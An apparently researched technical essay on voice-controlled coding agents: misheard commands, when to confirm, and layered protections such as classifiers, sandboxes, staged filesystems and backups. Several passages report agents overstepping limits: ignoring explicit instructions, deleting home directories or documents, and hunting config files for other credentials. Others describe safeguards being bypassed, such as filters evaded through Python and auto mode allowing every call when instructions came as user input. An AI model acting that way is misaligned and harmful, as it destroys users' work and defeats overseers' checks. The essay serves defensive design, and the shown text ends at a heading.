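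The agent should run a command only if it heard the words correctly, the speaker was addressing it, and the speaker is entitled to give the instruction. Latif and colleagues point out that $p$, the probability that all three conditions hold, can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, $p$ is about 0.86. Push-to-talk makes it more likely that the user is addressing the agent, which leaves recognition as the main uncertainty.

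Many recognizers give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognizers on 90 English recordings, treating every word that scored below a threshold as a suspected error. Depending on the recognizer, 41 to 55 percent of the suspected words were wrong, and the method caught 36 to 64 percent of the wrong words. A product would probably do worse, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript after seeing the errors.

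The recognizer gives no confidence score to words it leaves out. If it omits "don't" from "don't drop the test tables", every remaining word may be correct and have a high score.

Noise makes confidence scores less trustworthy. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, found that a medium-sized version of Whisper was fairly well calibrated on clean and moderately noisy recordings. But when the noise had at least three times the power of the speech, 11.1 percent of all tokens were wrong and had a confidence of 0.7 or more. A correction step that lowered suspicious scores reduced this to 6.6 percent.

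Well-calibrated scores may still fail to separate right words from wrong ones. In the least noisy recordings that Huo and colleagues tested, a threshold that let through a quarter of the wrong tokens also flagged about a quarter of the correct ones. Special training can improve the scores. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper to score the words of a transcript while listening to the audio. The large version clearly outperformed a standard confidence estimator on every dataset they used.

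In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) tried to detect errors that the speaker could fix by repeating a few words. They used recordings of meetings and dinner parties made from across the room. Entropy, a common measure of a recognizer's uncertainty, is high when the recognizer spreads its probability over many alternatives. With the threshold set so that 70 percent of flagged tokens were real errors, entropy detected 4 to 18.5 percent of the errors, depending on the dataset. The researchers also trained a scorer to predict which words would change if the recording were cleaner. It detected 32.5 to 49.4 percent of the errors in three datasets but only 10 percent in the fourth. A headset microphone would make the task easier, but these results don't suggest that an agent can rely on such scores to detect a misheard verb.

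An n-best list includes the transcripts that scored just below the recognizer's top result. In the invented example, "trash" scored 0.49 and "stash" 0.46, so $p$ is about one half. The software could generate a command for each transcript and ask the user only if the commands' effects differ. It would then ask when the transcripts differ over "stash" and "trash", but not when they differ only over "the" and "a".

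Pan recommends including the list in the language model's prompt and says research has shown that this helps. The research only partly supports him. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty*, Dighe, Su and colleagues (2023) asked a language model whether recorded remarks were meant for a voice assistant. They tested the model before and after training it on the task, giving it either the top transcript or a list with a score for each entry.

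| Model and input | Requests to the assistant accepted | Remarks to people wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, top transcript | 91.5% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, eight transcripts | 85.9% | 43.0% |
| Trained, top transcript | 90.5% | 8.3% |
| Trained, eight transcripts | 91.8% | 4.7% |

The n-best list made the untrained model worse and the trained model better. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that a classifier trained on top of a language model used such lists much better than prompting alone did. Dighe and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, which is small and old, and a current model may be able to use the list without training. A team can check this by running its test requests with and without the list. The list doesn't help if it doesn't include the words the user said.

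A second recognizer can provide independent evidence of what the user said, especially if it makes different kinds of errors. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, compared eleven dictation systems. On whispered English, Zoom's recognizer and two from AssemblyAI left out 26 to 28 percent of the words, while seven others left out at most 3 percent. Both AssemblyAI models dropped at least the last three words from 4 of the 16 whispered recordings. Another company's recognizer might keep a final "except the invoices" that these models drop, and the difference between the transcripts would give the agent a reason to ask.

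Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because recognizers can make the same mistake. In the same study, 21 of the 220 recordings in other languages, mostly Arabic dialects, had a WER above 30 percent with all eleven systems. The authors work for a dictation company, and most of the English results come from one speaker. But even if two recognizers' errors are independent, and each mistakes "stash" for "trash" in 2 percent of requests, both make the mistake in 4 of every 10,000 requests to stash. The rule allows fewer than 2 wrong actions in 10,000 when eight hours of work are at stake.

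Finally, the language model could estimate its own uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own probabilities are poor at revealing its confident errors, and instead measures how unlikely the answer is according to a second model's probabilities. This might catch a badly chosen command, but it would do little to catch a plausible mishearing, since both models would read the same wrong transcript.

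Models are also poor at recognizing when to stop. Latif and colleagues cite AgentAbstain, a test that pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. The best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs, and some agents realized they should have stopped only after taking an irreversible step. The agents received typed text, so speech-recognition errors did not cause these failures.

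### High confidence in the wrong word

A recognizer with high average accuracy can still be unreliable when it outputs a dangerous word. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the recognizer was right 95.5 percent of the time, but $p$ was only 0.69 when the transcript contained "trash". An agent that used the average accuracy would greatly underestimate the risk.

Confidence scores can be accurate on average but too high for one rare verb, because most words in a calibration test are easy or harmless. A transcript can also read fluently and still be wrong, so a team can't assume that noise will leave visible damage. In the noise tests of *REMORA* (2026), a study of a voice assistant that stores memories for its user, the word error rate nearly doubled while the share of omitted words stayed below 0.27 percent, because the recognizer replaced words instead of leaving gaps. By contrast,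 Mansoor and colleagues found that most errors were missing words when several people were talking in the background.

No realistic test could show that a confidence score is good enough to let the agent run the most destructive commands without asking. If a mistake would destroy eight hours of work, the agent should skip the question only when the error rate is below 1.7 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a team would need about 17,000 independent recordings of the word with no errors to demonstrate that rate.

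The harm a mistake could do is a more useful input to this decision than the recognizer's confidence. In a simulation by Latif and colleagues with an overconfident recognizer, policies that ignored potential harm got about 7 percent of high-risk actions wrong. Policies that considered it, and that the researchers had calibrated or tuned, got at most 0.3 percent wrong. A set of hand-written rules also considered harm but still got 7.4 percent wrong, so considering it isn't enough if the thresholds are poor. On recorded speech, removing the measure of risk from the design they studied most led to five times as many wrong high-risk actions.

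A coding agent should run read-only commands without asking, but always ask before running a command that could destroy hours of work. Confidence scores and n-best lists are mainly useful for the commands in between, and they can also help the agent identify which word to ask about. Under similar instructions for judging voice agents in *EVA-Bench* (2026), an agent should clear up ambiguity before it changes data or does something irreversible, but should ask about a simple lookup only if the lookup fails.

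An agent can't use Wang and colleagues' failure predictor to decide when to ask before acting, because the predictor compares the transcript with the correct text, which isn't available when the agent is in use.

### What to put in the question

The simplest way for the agent to ask is to repeat the transcript, as in "Trash the changes and switch to main?" This checks whether the recognizer transcribed the words correctly, but not whether the model chose the right command for them. Users can also easily miss a transcription error when the agent asks aloud, because someone who expects to hear "stash" may not notice that the agent said "trash".

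A better question names the effect and the target, such as "This will permanently discard your edits in 12 files. Should I discard them or keep them?" The user can see that she didn't ask to lose her edits, without having to notice a difference of two sounds. She would also catch the mistake if the model had received the correct transcript and chosen `git restore .` anyway.

The details in a confirmation question should come from the computer, not from the model's summary, which may be wrong in the same way as the command. For `git restore .`, the software can count the files that `git diff --name-only` lists. For a `find` command ending in `-delete`, it can run the command without `-delete` and show what matches. `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would remove.

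When two folder names sound alike, saying the name aloud may not be enough to identify the target. If a user asks to delete `beta` and the agent hears `data`, the user could mishear "Delete the data folder?" nearly as easily as the agent misheard the request. Adding the folder's contents, as in "Delete the data folder, with 3,000 customer uploads?", gives the user a second chance to notice the mistake.

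Pan suggests asking only about the doubtful part, as in "fifteen hundred dollars, or fifteen thousand?", which saves the user from repeating the whole request. Latif and colleagues use "fifteen or fifty?" for a parcel address, but the user then has to answer with one of the same two confusable words. The agent could ask "one five or five zero?" instead. Parashar and colleagues note that speech recognizers still get homophones wrong when the speaker repeats them in a quiet room, so asking someone to repeat "cache" won't distinguish it from "cash".

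The same applies to "stash" and "trash", which are at phoneme distance 2. "Keep" and "delete" are at distance 4 and describe what will happen. Developers should test answer words the same way they test the words in requests.

When the agent proposes an action, the user can also correct it more easily. *Still Between Us?* (2026), a study of interruptions by other people, includes instructions for an assistant that hears a bystander's suggestion. They recommend asking "Should I add 'decaf coffee' to the list instead?" rather than "Did you say decaf?" The user can then approve, reject or alter the change. A coding agent can propose the safer of two commands by asking, "Should I save the edits so you can get them back later?"

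A user can choose the wrong item from a list even while looking at it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices described such a case in 2024 in ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?*. A prescriber who wanted prochlorperazine dictated a drug name, then selected procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, from the list of medications the software showed him. A pharmacist noticed that the patient had no history of cancer and called the prescriber, who canceled the order. Nobody knows which name he had dictated, so the case is evidence of a failed confirmation but not necessarily of a recognition error.

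If the list had said "chemotherapy" next to the drug's name, the prescriber might have noticed his mistake. The pharmacist caught it by comparing the order with the patient's condition, a check that didn't depend on the dictation. A coding agent can similarly check whether a supposedly abandoned folder contains files that someone changed that morning. The case is also a reason not to show users an n-best list of possible transcriptions and let them choose. "Stash the changes" and "trash the changes" would appear one above the other, and a user could confuse them just as a prescriber can confuse two similar drug names.

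The same article describes a dictated note in a patient's record that gave an insulin dose of 80 units instead of 8. The doctor did not know about the error, and the patient died after moving to a rehabilitation facility. Some hospitals add a disclaimer that a record may contain recognition errors, but readers must then find the errors themselves, often without any way of knowing what the doctor said.

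### Screen or speech

Before the agent overwrites 12 files, a screen can show their names and contents, distinguish `cache` from `cash`, and keep the text visible while the user thinks. Reading the names aloud takes much longer, and the user may have forgotten the first by the time she hears the last. But if she is talking to the agent because she is away from her desk, she won't see the screen, and a spoken question can draw her attention to it.

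Using both speech and a screen seems best for destructive commands. The agent can say "this will discard edits in 12 files" and show the list of files. If no screen is available, it can postpone the command or choose a reversible one.

Users may miss a recognition error even when the transcript is on screen. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 people to correct German transcripts while listening to the recordings. Participants reduced the word error rate by 47 percent without highlighting, by 48 percent when the software underlined suspicious words, and by 45 percent when a stricter threshold underlined more of them. The differences were not statistically significant. The recordings were long and participants couldn't replay them, so checking one's own seven-word request should be easier. Still, stating that the edits will disappear is more likely to help than underlining "trash".

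### Making sure the "yes" is real

In May 2018 an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, sent a recording of a family's private conversation to one of their contacts. Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, reports that a woman near Portland, Oregon, learned of it when one of her husband's employees phoned and told her to unplug the devices. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* gives Amazon's account of the sequence:

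1. The device mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and started listening.
2. It interpreted what followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked "To whom?" and took more of the conversation for a contact's name.
4. Alexa said the name, asked "right?" and interpreted further conversation as "right".

Amazon called the sequence unlikely. If the four errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the sequence would happen once in 100 million opportunities, but they weren't independent, because the same ongoing conversation supplied an answer to every question. Asking two questions in a row therefore gave much less protection than two separate checks. The questions gave no protection to people who didn't hear them or didn't realize the device was waiting for an answer.

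"Right" is an especially poor confirmation word because people say it constantly. Better recognition wouldn't solve this. Dighe and colleagues tested a recognizer on single-word recordings from a collection with 35 different words, and everything it transcribed as "right" really was "right". In a conversation, a correctly transcribed "right" can still be an answer to somebody else.

| Word | Share of its transcripts that were correct | Share of spoken examples recognized |
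|---|---|---|
| yes | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| no | 83.4% | 98.3% |
| right | 100.0% | 87.1% |
| stop | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| go | 99.7% | 81.3% |

In about one in six transcripts of "no", the speaker had said another word. That error does little harm because the agent only has to ask again, but a false "yes" can lead it to destroy the user's files. The agent should therefore treat anything that resembles a refusal as a refusal, including "wait", "hang on" and a confused question, and proceed only with clear approval. If it hears silence, noise or an unclear answer, it should leave the files alone.

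A confirmation phrase that states the command's effect is harder to produce by accident than a simple "yes". If the agent requires "discard twelve files", it won't act on a colleague's "okay" or an acknowledgment mistakenly transcribed from noise. Saying the effect aloud also gives the user another chance to notice a mistake. The phrase should change with the command, because users soon repeat a fixed one, such as "confirm deletion", out of habit.

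Confirming a command with a keypress bypasses the speech recognizer, so a conversation in the room can't trigger it. But users can still press a key without reading the question, especially one they use all the time, such as Enter. Software can require a different key for destructive commands and ignore any key pressed before the question appeared. If users confirm by speech, the software should likewise ignore audio recorded before the question ended, or it may mistake the agent's own voice for the user's answer.

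### The cost of asking too often

If a programmer makes 200 requests a day and each question takes 5 seconds to answer, asking every time takes about 17 minutes. Asking only before the five requests that could destroy something takes 25 seconds. The larger problem with asking every time is probably that she stops reading the questions. Suppose the harmless ones have led her to approve 90 percent of questions automatically, so $f=0.9$. With $p=0.98$ and eight hours of work at risk, asking is still worthwhile, but her habit removes most of the protection it provides, and the expected loss from false approvals rises to about 520 seconds per request.

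The simple rule misses this effect because it treats each question separately and gives $q$ a fixed value. Latif and colleagues saw a related problem when they tuned one of their systems only to maximize expected benefit. The system never acted, and it asked a question 78 percent of the time. They conclude that designers must track the burden on the user as a separate goal.

The better designs still asked quite often. On recorded speech from smart glasses, they asked a question on roughly a quarter of valid requests and in more than a third of cases where the person was talking to someone else, interrupting the conversation. When the researchers assumed that only 80 percent of questions succeeded, the share of valid requests that their main design completed dropped from 84.6 to 79 percent. In their simulation, the same kind of design asked less often when risky actions were rarer or questions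 carried a higher penalty.

Parashar and colleagues treat the burden of interrupting someone as separate from the burden of each word the person must repeat. Their system groups neighboring doubtful words and asks a single question about them, quoting the words on either side and asking what came between. A language model then changes only that part of the transcript, so the repair can't introduce an error elsewhere. Together, these steps reduced word error rate by up to 24 percent. It would also make sense for a coding agent to ask one question about several deletions in the same plan, provided the list is short enough to read.

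An agent can avoid many questions by first checking what it can, such as whether a folder exists or there are unsaved edits. Choosing a reversible command also lowers $C$, often by enough that the agent doesn't need to ask.

### Users who can't use a keyboard

Some programmers dictate because an injury or disability makes typing painful or impossible. Requiring a keypress to confirm a command excludes them from the work the agent was supposed to make possible. A foot pedal, head-operated switch or eye tracker can give the same protection as a keypress, because none of them relies on speech recognition. The software should let users choose one of these devices to approve commands.

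A user who can only confirm by voice needs a phrase that the recognizer transcribes reliably in her own speech. A longer phrase is less likely to be triggered by accident, but the recognizer is more likely to get part of it wrong. If it gets each word wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, it will get all of a four-word phrase right only 66 percent of the time, and the user will have to repeat about a third of her approvals. She could record several candidates and choose a short one that the recognizer rarely misses and that she seldom says in conversation. Even if the phrase is short, the agent can name the command's effect and the affected files in its question.

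For people with a speech disorder, the recognizer makes more errors and each question may take longer to answer. With $p=0.9$ and $q=20$ seconds, the rule no longer favors asking before re-running the tests, because the expected loss is only 9 seconds, less than the time needed to answer. With eight hours of work at risk, the expected loss is 2,883 seconds, so the agent should still ask, but save the user effort by making the question easier to answer.

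For users with disordered speech, a high confidence score doesn't justify skipping the confirmation question. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a language model corrected transcripts of such speech. In one dataset, the confidence scores were informative but missed many errors. The model made helpful corrections to 63.8 percent of the utterances with below-average confidence and 17.5 percent of those with above-average confidence.

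A time limit of a few seconds can also cut off people who speak slowly, stutter or pause to find a word. If its question expires, the agent should keep the files and let the user answer later without repeating the request. Deleting the files unless the user objects in time would put the greatest risk on the people who need longest to answer.

A blind programmer needs to hear the command's effect and target, since a list on the screen may be slow to explore with a screen reader. The microphone can also pick up the screen reader's voice. If the screen reader reads out the confirmation phrase, the recognizer might accept that as her approval, so the software should stop listening while the screen reader is speaking, or she should use headphones.

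## Limiting the damage when a misheard command gets through

A permission check is often the last safeguard before a command changes files. Some checks use the transcript to determine whether the user asked for the action. If the recognizer turns "stash the changes" into "trash the changes", the same error that leads the agent to discard the edits also makes the transcript appear to authorize it.

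### How a misheard request becomes authorization

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced auto mode as the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in this mode from version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order of the checks. Apart from some exceptions for sensitive files and folders, the first step that applies decides what happens:

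1. If one of the user's own rules matches the action, Claude Code allows it, denies it or prompts the user, as the rule specifies.
2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands.

The classifier has four tiers of rules, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user says. Soft-deny rules also block actions, but allow rules can make exceptions to them. A user's message also lifts a soft block if it "directly and specifically describes the exact action" Claude is about to take. A general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

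The classifier blocks `git restore .` by default, on the presumption that the command would discard uncommitted changes. The only built-in hard-deny rule named in the guide covers data exfiltration (sending private data to outsiders), so the block on `git restore .` appears to be a soft one. The table applies these rules to invented requests, and its results are inferred from the documentation, not tested.

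| What the user said | What the classifier reads | Command | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| stash the changes | stash the changes | `git restore .` | Block, because the user didn't ask to discard anything |
| clean up the project | clean up the project | `git restore .` | Block, because the request is too general |
| stash the changes | trash the changes | `git restore .` | Allow, because the message describes the action |
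| tear down the test servers | tear down the west servers | `terraform -chdir=west destroy -auto-approve` | Allow, because the message names the servers |

The classifier can detect when the model chooses a command that conflicts with a correct transcript, but after a mishearing the command matches the transcript. The classifier might still block the command because "trash the changes" is too vague. Claude would then look for another way to proceed and might stash the edits after all.

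Claude Code also runs `git status` before a command that could discard work, and adds to the classifier's input whether the project has uncommitted changes. This helps when the user has forgotten about them. But a misheard request to trash the changes already implies that there are some, so finding them would only make the request look more reasonable.

A lost negation has a similar effect. The classifier treats a boundary stated in the conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block matching actions. If the recognizer misses the "don't" in "don't drop the test tables", the boundary becomes a specific request to drop them.

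A result in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fits this reasoning. They measured which unnecessary tool calls auto mode and four other defenses would allow in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. To make the agent propose a particular call, they put an instruction in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. The tests did not involve speech or shell commands.

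The classifier can also mistake weaker evidence for consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. One user, for example, had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't mention a force-push and is much weaker evidence of consent than "trash the changes."

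Withholding the user's messages from the classifier would prevent this. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A better approach is to judge a command only by what it does, and let the user decide whether to run the destructive ones. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that labels an operation destructive even if the user has explicitly permitted it. Its definition of discarding local changes includes `git restore .` but not `git stash`. The label therefore doesn't depend on which verb the recognizer heard, and software could ask the user to confirm any command that receives it.

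A Claude Code user can come close to this by adding a hard-deny rule in plain English, such as "Never discard uncommitted edits." The classifier interprets the rule's meaning, so the rule can also cover unusual ways of writing the command. A user who wants to discard edits must then run the command herself or leave auto mode. The list of hard-deny rules must include the entry `"$defaults"`, or it will replace the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

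Claude and the classifier also read the project's `CLAUDE.md` file. A team could state there that people dictate their requests and that Claude must confirm before discarding anything. This is worth doing because auto mode otherwise nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. However, a written instruction is weaker than a rule that the software enforces.

### Checks in other coding agents

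*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues) compares the checks in six coding agents, based on their documentation and source code. The table shows the findings for all but Claude Code. Companies often change their products' defaults, so anyone assessing a product should check its current version.

| Agent | Built-in tools can change project files | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox | What it can roll back |
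|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Without asking | 120 | On by default | Nothing |
| Cursor | Without asking | None | On by default | Changes by built-in tools |
| OpenCode | Without asking | 10 | None | Changes recorded in a separate Git history |
| Gemini CLI | After asking | 75 | Optional | Changes recorded in a separate Git history |
| Copilot in VS Code | After asking | 122 | Optional | Changes by built-in tools |

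If a command fails in the sandbox, both Codex and Cursor ask the user whether to rerun it outside the sandbox. Codex also has an automatic reviewer comparable to Claude Code's classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the default sandbox, this reviewer checks only requests that leave the workspace. A misheard `rm -rf data` stays inside the project, so the reviewer would not check it, although one of Codex's command rules might still catch it.

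Some agents combine fixed rules with approval prompts. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) refuses `rm -rf` and `git reset --hard` by default, runs a short list of read-only commands without asking, and requests approval for everything else. It would therefore refuse to delete `data` and would ask before running `git restore .`, whatever the transcript contained.

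Other agents depend on the model to follow instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a prompt that requires confirmation before deleting files or overwriting uncommitted changes. The prompt lets the agent skip this step if the user explicitly asks it to work more autonomously, but a recognizer could also mistake other speech for that request. Models also break explicit instructions, as Zhong and colleagues found in 56 of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files.

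### Whether people read the prompt

A confirmation prompt lets the user catch a mishearing that an automatic check can't, but only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which most people approved a dangerous command.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

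The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89 percent). The figures that Anthropic published imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more permission prompts. This supports prompting only for commands that can destroy something. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. They may read plans more carefully, though they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

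Anthropic was studying its own product and published the results to support making it the default. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own files, so they may have been less careful. The main problem with applying the result to speech is that the dangerous command presumably didn't match anything the tester had requested, which allowed the classifier to catch it. After a mishearing, the command matches the request as transcribed, so auto mode would probably block far fewer than 89 percent.

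The same post compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded how explicit each request was. If it graded a misheard deletion request from the transcript, it would treat the deletion as requested, and neither figure would include it. Zhong and colleagues likewise excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

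### Protections that don't depend on the transcript

Other protections work the same way whether or not the recognizer transcribed the command correctly. The table shows how they would apply to the invented examples, assuming the team has configured each protection for these commands.

| Mishearing and command | Rule that always prompts | Sandbox | Narrow credentials | Moving files to the bin | Staging or snapshots | Off-machine backup |
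|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stash" as "trash": `git restore .` | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Up to the last backup |
| "beta" as "data", "merge" as "purge", "move" as "remove": `rm` | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Up to the last backup |
| "fifty" as "fifteen", or a lost exception: `find … -delete` | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Up to the last backup |
| "two" as "new": `git branch -D` | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | If it includes Git's own files |
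| lost "dot": `rm -rf /build` | Yes | If the folder is off limits | No | Yes | If they cover that folder | If it includes that folder |
| "test" as "west": `terraform destroy` | Yes | If it blocks the cloud service | Yes | No | No | Data only |
| lost "don't": `DROP TABLE` | Yes | If it blocks the database | Yes | No | Only for local database files | If it includes the database |

#### Rules that always prompt

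In Claude Code, an ask rule forces a permission prompt even in auto mode, because the software applies the rule before the classifier runs. It also works in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most other checks. A rule such as `Bash(git restore *)` covers the main example, and `Bash(rm *)` covers deletions that start with `rm`.

These rules match the beginning of a command, so the rule for `git restore` misses `git -C shop restore .`, which does the same thing as running `git restore .` inside the `shop` folder. `git reset --hard` and `git checkout -- .` need their own rules. A hook (here, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call) can inspect the whole command. For `find`, it could check for `-delete` without affecting ordinary searches.

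Even a hook can't catch every command that deletes a file. Zhong and colleagues found more than 50 reports in which a command got past a text filter, for example by deleting files through Python instead of `rm`. An agent that follows a misheard request may also choose a form that the rules don't cover, even without trying to avoid them.

An ask rule for `rm` is especially useful in `acceptEdits` mode, which normally runs `rm` inside the project without a prompt or a classifier check. Without the rule, if the recognizer turned "move the drafts" into "remove the drafts", the deletion would start immediately.

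In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve an `rm` command aimed at the home directory, the project's main folder or a top-level folder such as `/build`. Manual mode, which asks before most actions, prompts the user. Auto mode instead sends the command to the classifier, which could treat a misheard request as permission. Adding an ask rule for `rm` restores the prompt in auto mode.

#### A sandbox and narrow credentials

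A sandbox that allows changes only inside the project would stop an agent from erasing the home directory with `rm -rf ~/`, which an agent did in one report that Zhong and colleagues collected. It wouldn't stop `rm -rf data`, because the agent needs to change project files to do its job. The damage stayed within the project in 58 percent of the reports where the researchers knew its extent.

A team can protect the user's edits by giving the agent a separate clone of the project inside the sandbox, so that a misheard command can destroy only the agent's copy. A Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, gives less protection because it shares branches and stashes with the original folder. But with either one, the agent can't stash edits that exist only in the user's folder, so the user has to stash them herself.

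Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended isolated environments and warned that the mode's classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

Narrow credentials protect systems outside the computer the agent runs on. If the agent's cloud account can change only the test servers, `terraform -chdir=west destroy` fails when the recognizer mishears "test" as "west". Similarly, if the recognizer misses the "don't" in "don't drop the table", the agent still can't drop the table if its database account lacks permission to do so.

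A sandbox limits the damage only if the agent can't find a more powerful credential than the one it was given. In one incident recorded by Anthropic, an agent failed to log in and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. The sandbox should therefore hide every credential the task doesn't require.

#### Moving files to the bin

A command-line tool such as `trash` on a Mac moves files to the desktop's bin instead of deleting them. If the team blocks `rm` and tells the agent to use this tool, the user can recover `data` from the bin as long as nobody has emptied it. Using a shell alias to make `rm` run the tool is less reliable because Bash normally ignores aliases in commands that another program runs.

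Files that `git restore .` overwrites or that `find` deletes don't go to the bin. On Macs and many Linux systems, the bin is inside the home directory, so erasing that directory also erases the bin.

#### Why Git may have no copy

Programmers often assume that Git can restore anything in a project, but it holds only what someone has given it.

| Kind of work | What Git holds |
|---|---|
| Text typed in an editor but not saved | Nothing |
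| Saved edits that nobody has staged | Only the earlier version |
| A new file that nobody has added to Git | Nothing |
| An ignored file, such as local settings | Usually nothing |
| A staged edit | A copy, which can be hard to find after `git reset --hard` |
| A committed edit | A copy in the project's `.git` folder |

Unsaved text survives both `git restore .` and `git clean -f` as long as the editor stays open. Even if the agent correctly hears a request to stash the changes, `git stash` leaves out untracked files unless the agent adds `--include-untracked`, so a later `git clean -f` could still delete them.

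Deleting the whole project folder usually also deletes `.git` and the local history in it, but commits pushed to another computer survive. One report collected by Zhong and colleagues describes a Git command that destroyed a day's uncommitted work.

An agent's own undo feature may not help. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot track changes made with their built-in editing tools but not those made by shell commands, which caused 65 percent of the damage in the reports.

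#### Staged file changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version elsewhere and leaves the original unchanged. When the agent deletes one, YoloFS hides it from the agent and records the deletion. The user can review all the changes, then commit or discard them. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every operation, so the agent can return to an earlier state.

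In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the goal, so the agent left them for the user to review. A misheard deletion resembles those three because the agent believes the user wanted it. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer user interactions than the baseline and had the same 99 percent success rate.

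Wu and colleagues later tested YoloFS on 102 tasks with hidden damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of them, but 35.3 percent of the tasks still ended in harm. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and reports the changes to a second model. If that model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced the share of tasks ending in harm to 7.8 percent and wrongly blocked 1 percent of matching tasks with harmless tools.

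Caper has the same weakness as auto mode when a request is misheard. Its second model compares the changes with the user's request, and if that request was misheard as "trash the changes", losing the edits matches it. The report of what changed would be more useful to the user, because she could see that her edits would disappear before she accepted the command.

A user reviewing staged changes can still miss the error in the main example, because the project's files look the same after `git stash` and `git restore .`. If she accepts the changes without checking that Git has saved her edits, YoloFS makes the loss permanent.

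Staging also can't reverse actions outside the filesystem. In Wu and colleagues' other set of tests, agents using YoloFS caused slightly more harm than agents with no approval system (21.2 against 19.7 percent), because YoloFS can't take back a password once an agent has sent it. It can't restore a cloud server that Terraform has destroyed, either.

#### Snapshots and backups

Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots, which record every saved file at one moment, including files that Git ignores. With hourly snapshots, a misheard command can destroy at most about an hour of edits. Taking a snapshot just before each destructive command reduces the loss to almost nothing.

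This can also make a question unnecessary under the ask-or-act rule. Suppose that the user notices the mistake and restores the snapshot in two minutes. With the earlier values of $p=0.98$, a gain of 30 seconds and a question that takes 5, the expected loss from acting without asking is

$$0.02\times(30+120)=3\text{ seconds}$$

If a misheard command destroys four hours of edits and the user notices only after the system has deleted the snapshot, she can't recover them. A team should therefore keep snapshots for at least several days.

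Snapshots on the same disk disappear if the disk fails, and an agent with enough access can delete them. In one of the reports, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, which destroyed the checkpoints the user needed to recover them. An off-machine backup avoids these problems if the agent's account can't change or delete it. If a home directory were lost, for example, the backup would still contain the files, but a Git repository stored in that directory would be gone.

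A synchronized folder isn't a substitute for a backup, because the service can copy a deletion to every device. Cloud storage can also leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. In another report, an agent copied such placeholders from iCloud and then removed the originals, which destroyed 110 legal documents.

Backups also help with mistakes nobody predicted. In the reports where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the damage couldn't be fully undone. Another 29 percent took some effort to repair, such as finding a backup.

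### Stopping a command that is already running

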